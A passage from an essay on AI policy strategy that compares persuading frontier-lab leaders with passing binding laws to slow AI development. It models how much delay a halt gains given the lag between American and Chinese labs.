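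In this version, Amodei, who puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, would be willing to slow down with others but not alone, which is roughly his stated position. He would have to be far more afraid to stop alone. Persuasion can get a leader to offer to slow down if rivals do too, but someone still has to get the rivals to agree.

### The case for giving lab heads no vote

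Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* warns policymakers against any plan that needs Sam Altman's consent. They write that if he tried to shut OpenAI down tomorrow, the company and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him, and that if he succeeded, another company or country would build superintelligence instead.

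Altman has since paused some training and kept his job, and Anthropic's share price rose on the day Amodei announced a delay. Boards and investors evidently tolerate short, partial pauses. But Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about a shutdown, and no lab head has tried anything that would cut off most of their company's revenue.

Lab leaders are also not typical of AI experts. Someone who thinks the race is indefensible is unlikely to found a frontier lab, and investors who want growth are unlikely to choose that person to run one. Suppose 100 people are qualified to run Halden, and 60 of them would stop if the evidence of danger became strong. If investors choose from the other 40, evidence that would persuade most of the qualified people to stop will not persuade the person in charge.

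Worried people such as Amodei and Musk can pass this selection, but it favours those who think AI is safest in their own hands. Further proof of danger may only strengthen that belief.

Yudkowsky and Soares also don't consider the executives honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with, though they call Demis Hassabis the "least bad option" and say he has kept his word in dealings with them. They would rather policymakers consulted independent researchers and people who know how to make chips, build data centres and monitor foreign developers. Denying companies a veto over rules meant to restrain them makes sense, but officials still need facts that only the labs have. To get them, officials would have to question lab staff or compel the companies to answer.

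### What leaders say in private

In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe made a more specific accusation. They wrote that many lab leaders say privately that AI progress would stop in a saner world, but won't say so publicly because that would hurt their ability to race. They also complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to make a moratorium look extreme.

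Leahy and Gabe named no leader who had said this in private, so outsiders can't check the claim. Readers of their post objected that supporting a second-best policy isn't lying. A person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 because $15 might pass. Another reader wondered whether the people who kept quiet simply disagreed with them.

One reader offered a public example. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then turned to jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, said that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Asked again, Altman said his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". He was evasive, but within weeks he signed the statement on extinction, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide his fears.

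If Leahy and Gabe are right about the private conversations, these leaders don't need convincing. Getting them to repeat their private views in public would be more useful, because legislators and rivals could then hold them to what they said.

### Outreach that backfires

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI alignment, worries that hostile outreach, such as telling researchers "Screw you for hastening the apocalypse", will offend them and lead them to dismiss better arguments later because they sound familiar. He recommends clear teaching, gentle discussion when the subject comes up, and research that makes the case more rigorous. If he could magically make top researchers stop until safety work has advanced, he might, but he doesn't think people should directly set out to do so. He also accepts that some reasonable people know all the arguments and still put the chance of doom below 10%.

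His method suits a field with decades to spare, but is less suitable if AI could replace human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects.

Byrnes, quoted by Grace, also expected that trying to slow research through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that many researchers share the advocates' fear, so asking for caution is cooperating with them. Evidence from 2026 supports Grace on this point, since more than a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* and a few endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Byrnes's prediction that regulation would fail has held up better so far.

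Polite outreach can backfire too. Ambitious people who hear that AI could overpower humanity also hear that it will be enormously powerful, and some will want to build it themselves. Worry about other people's AI helped create both OpenAI and Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares have heard of people so frightened of Hassabis that they felt they had to start their own labs to beat him.

People who train frontier models are already in the race, so talking to them carries less of this risk than recruiting students does. But they are also the people best able to found another lab.

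### How much time a halt can gain

If the leading developer halts and the next developer doesn't slow, the halt delays a dangerous capability by at most the length of the halt or the next developer's lag, whichever is shorter, because the world gets the capability from whichever developer reaches it first. For example, if the next developer is two months behind, a six-month halt delays the capability by at most two months.

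It will be less if the leader carries on with other research during the halt, as Anthropic is doing.

When several developers halt together, *g* becomes the gap between the leader and the closest developer that continues. In the invented example below, the second, third and fourth American labs are two, three and four months behind the leader, and the Chinese labs are nine months behind.

| Who halts | First to carry on | Most a six-month halt can gain | Most a twelve-month halt can gain |
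|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | Second lab | 2 months | 2 months |
| Leader and second lab | Third lab | 3 months | 3 months |
| Leader, second and third labs | Fourth lab | 4 months | 4 months |
| All four American labs | Chinese labs | 6 months | 9 months |
| All American and Chinese labs | Nobody | 6 months | 12 months |

Nine months is a high estimate of China's lag behind American labs. It is the top of the range in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which looks at the effect of chip controls and a crackdown on copying. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to fourteen. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind on 3 December. With a gap that short, a six-month halt by every American lab would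 delay frontier AI by about three months.

The leading American labs are closer still to one another. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (roughly, "Why are American models ahead again?"), gives scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's best model scored 65, OpenAI's and Google's each scored 62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Points don't convert neatly into months, but Anthropic could gain the world little time by halting alone. The scores depend heavily on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world before Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in October, and it now ranks twelfth.

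### What the bound leaves out

The bound requires the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, most published figures instead give the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the leader took three months to get from the follower's current level to today's frontier, and the follower works half as fast, the backward-looking gap is three months and the forward-looking gap is six. Public rankings also omit unreleased models, which may be where a dangerous capability first appears.

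The bound also assumes that the follower keeps its pace when the leader stops. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important question is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the US through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Fortune that this doesn't fully explain the companies' progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

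A follower that copies the leader would slow down once the leader stopped producing new work, so a halt could gain more time than the measured gap. The same applies to a follower that relies on the leader's published research, if the leader stops publishing. But if a rival steals the halted lab's best unreleased model, *g* falls to almost nothing. Researchers who leave the halted lab for a rival also shorten *g*.

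The bound also doesn't measure safety. In another of Grace's models, one side puts all its effort into capabilities, and half of the second side's safety work also protects the first side's AI. With one plausible-looking set of numbers, the second side should work only on safety, even though this guarantees that it loses the race. Grace doesn't think the models are very good, and other numbers reverse the result. But a lab that halts and publishes useful safety research might help even if it doesn't cause any delay.

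### One more lab, or one rule

Persuading the leader is enough to get a delay of a few weeks, and persuading anyone else adds nothing. Talking to a chief executive makes the most sense in this case, and a law would be slow and clumsy by comparison.

For a delay of six months, the last American lab to join matters most. In the table, the second and third labs each add one month of delay when they join the leader. The fourth adds two months if the halt lasts six months and five if it lasts twelve, but nothing if it halts alone. Unfortunately, the last lab to agree is likely to be the one whose leader is hardest to persuade.

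A binding rule matters more when several labs near the frontier refuse to slow or stop, because persuading one of them gains little until the others join. A law could also bind labs that don't exist yet, which a private agreement wouldn't. If all four American labs agreed to a six-month halt, and some of their staff left to found a company that was soon only a month behind, the halt would gain at most one month instead of six.

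Lifland wants an international agreement because American law alone can't gain much more time than the US lead over China. He also wants the US government to be able to block training inside a lab. He expects officials to make contested decisions but thinks that is better than letting companies judge their own risks.

### How each route helps the other

Coxon's resignation is the best example of a persuaded insider making a law more likely. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that two days after the resignation, people familiar with Senate negotiations told Semafor it had largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill. The negotiators were the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. OpenAI was also urging Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, and said it would help build global standards "even if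 that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). One resignation apparently started the negotiations but wasn't enough to complete them. The senators might have made more progress in those three weeks if they had started with a bill that was already written and had sponsors.

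Laws in turn make restraint less of a competitive disadvantage for people who are already persuaded, since their rivals have to slow as well. A lab that has already adopted a waiting period also has a commercial reason to lobby for a law requiring the same wait, because the law would burden only its competitors. Anthropic has begun a short wait and is asking for a law that requires a longer one.

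Voluntary restraint can also weaken the case for a law. On 13 September, the day after Amodei and other leaders called for a slower pace, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, wanted the private sector to run any slowdown. Both might have opposed a law anyway, but the labs' promises gave them an alternative to point to. A lab that slows voluntarily can reduce this effect by naming the law it still wants, as Amodei has done.

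A weak law could do similar harm. If Halden would have chosen to wait 90 days and the law requires only 30, its investors will ask why it is waiting 60 days longer than it must.

Saunders also points to a bill that people can support without changing their minds about extinction. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which passed a House committee 52–0, would make state regulators and some utilities consider charging large data centres the full cost of the power infrastructure built for them. It would probably slow AI very little, because regulators could decide against the charge and rich labs could pay it. Still, it advanced while the safety talks stalled, which suggests that laws affecting AI move faster when voters can see the cost on their electricity bills.

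### Where the next dollar should go

The bound makes it possible to compare the two routes. Suppose the first three of the four American labs in the table will halt for six months but the fourth refuses. Persuading the fourth would raise the delay from four months to six, so a campaign that made this five percentage points likelier would gain a tenth of a month on average, or about three days. A law that halted all four labs for a year would raise the delay from four months to nine, so a campaign that made the law two percentage points likelier would gain the same amount.

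If the third lab also refuses, the delay without a law is three months, and persuading only the fourth lab adds nothing. The same legislative campaign is worth slightly more than before. A campaigner should therefore find out how many labs near the frontier are still refusing before spending money on persuasion.

The case for persuasion would be stronger if a leader who had refused to slow, such as Mark Zuckerberg, changed position after talks with staff or scientists, without an accident forcing the change. It would also be stronger if a lab kept a conditional promise to slow once its rivals had verifiably slowed. If a lab kept racing after its rivals had met its conditions, that would be a strong reason to put the money into legislation.

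The case for legislation would be stronger if congressional leaders scheduled a vote on a bill with real limits on the pace of AI development, or if California's legislators filled in the blanks in SB 27 with numbers that would force labs to change their plans. It would be weaker if labs technically complied with the new rules but still trained their models on schedule.

A funder could also test whether insiders help pass laws. Suppose 60 legislators are undecided about a pacing bill. Former lab researchers brief a random 30 of them, and independent scientists brief the rest with the same facts. If 12 in the first group and 5 in the second then support the bill, persuading more researchers to speak out would be a good use of money meant for legislation. If support is about equal, independent scientists can do the briefings without anyone having to resign from a lab.
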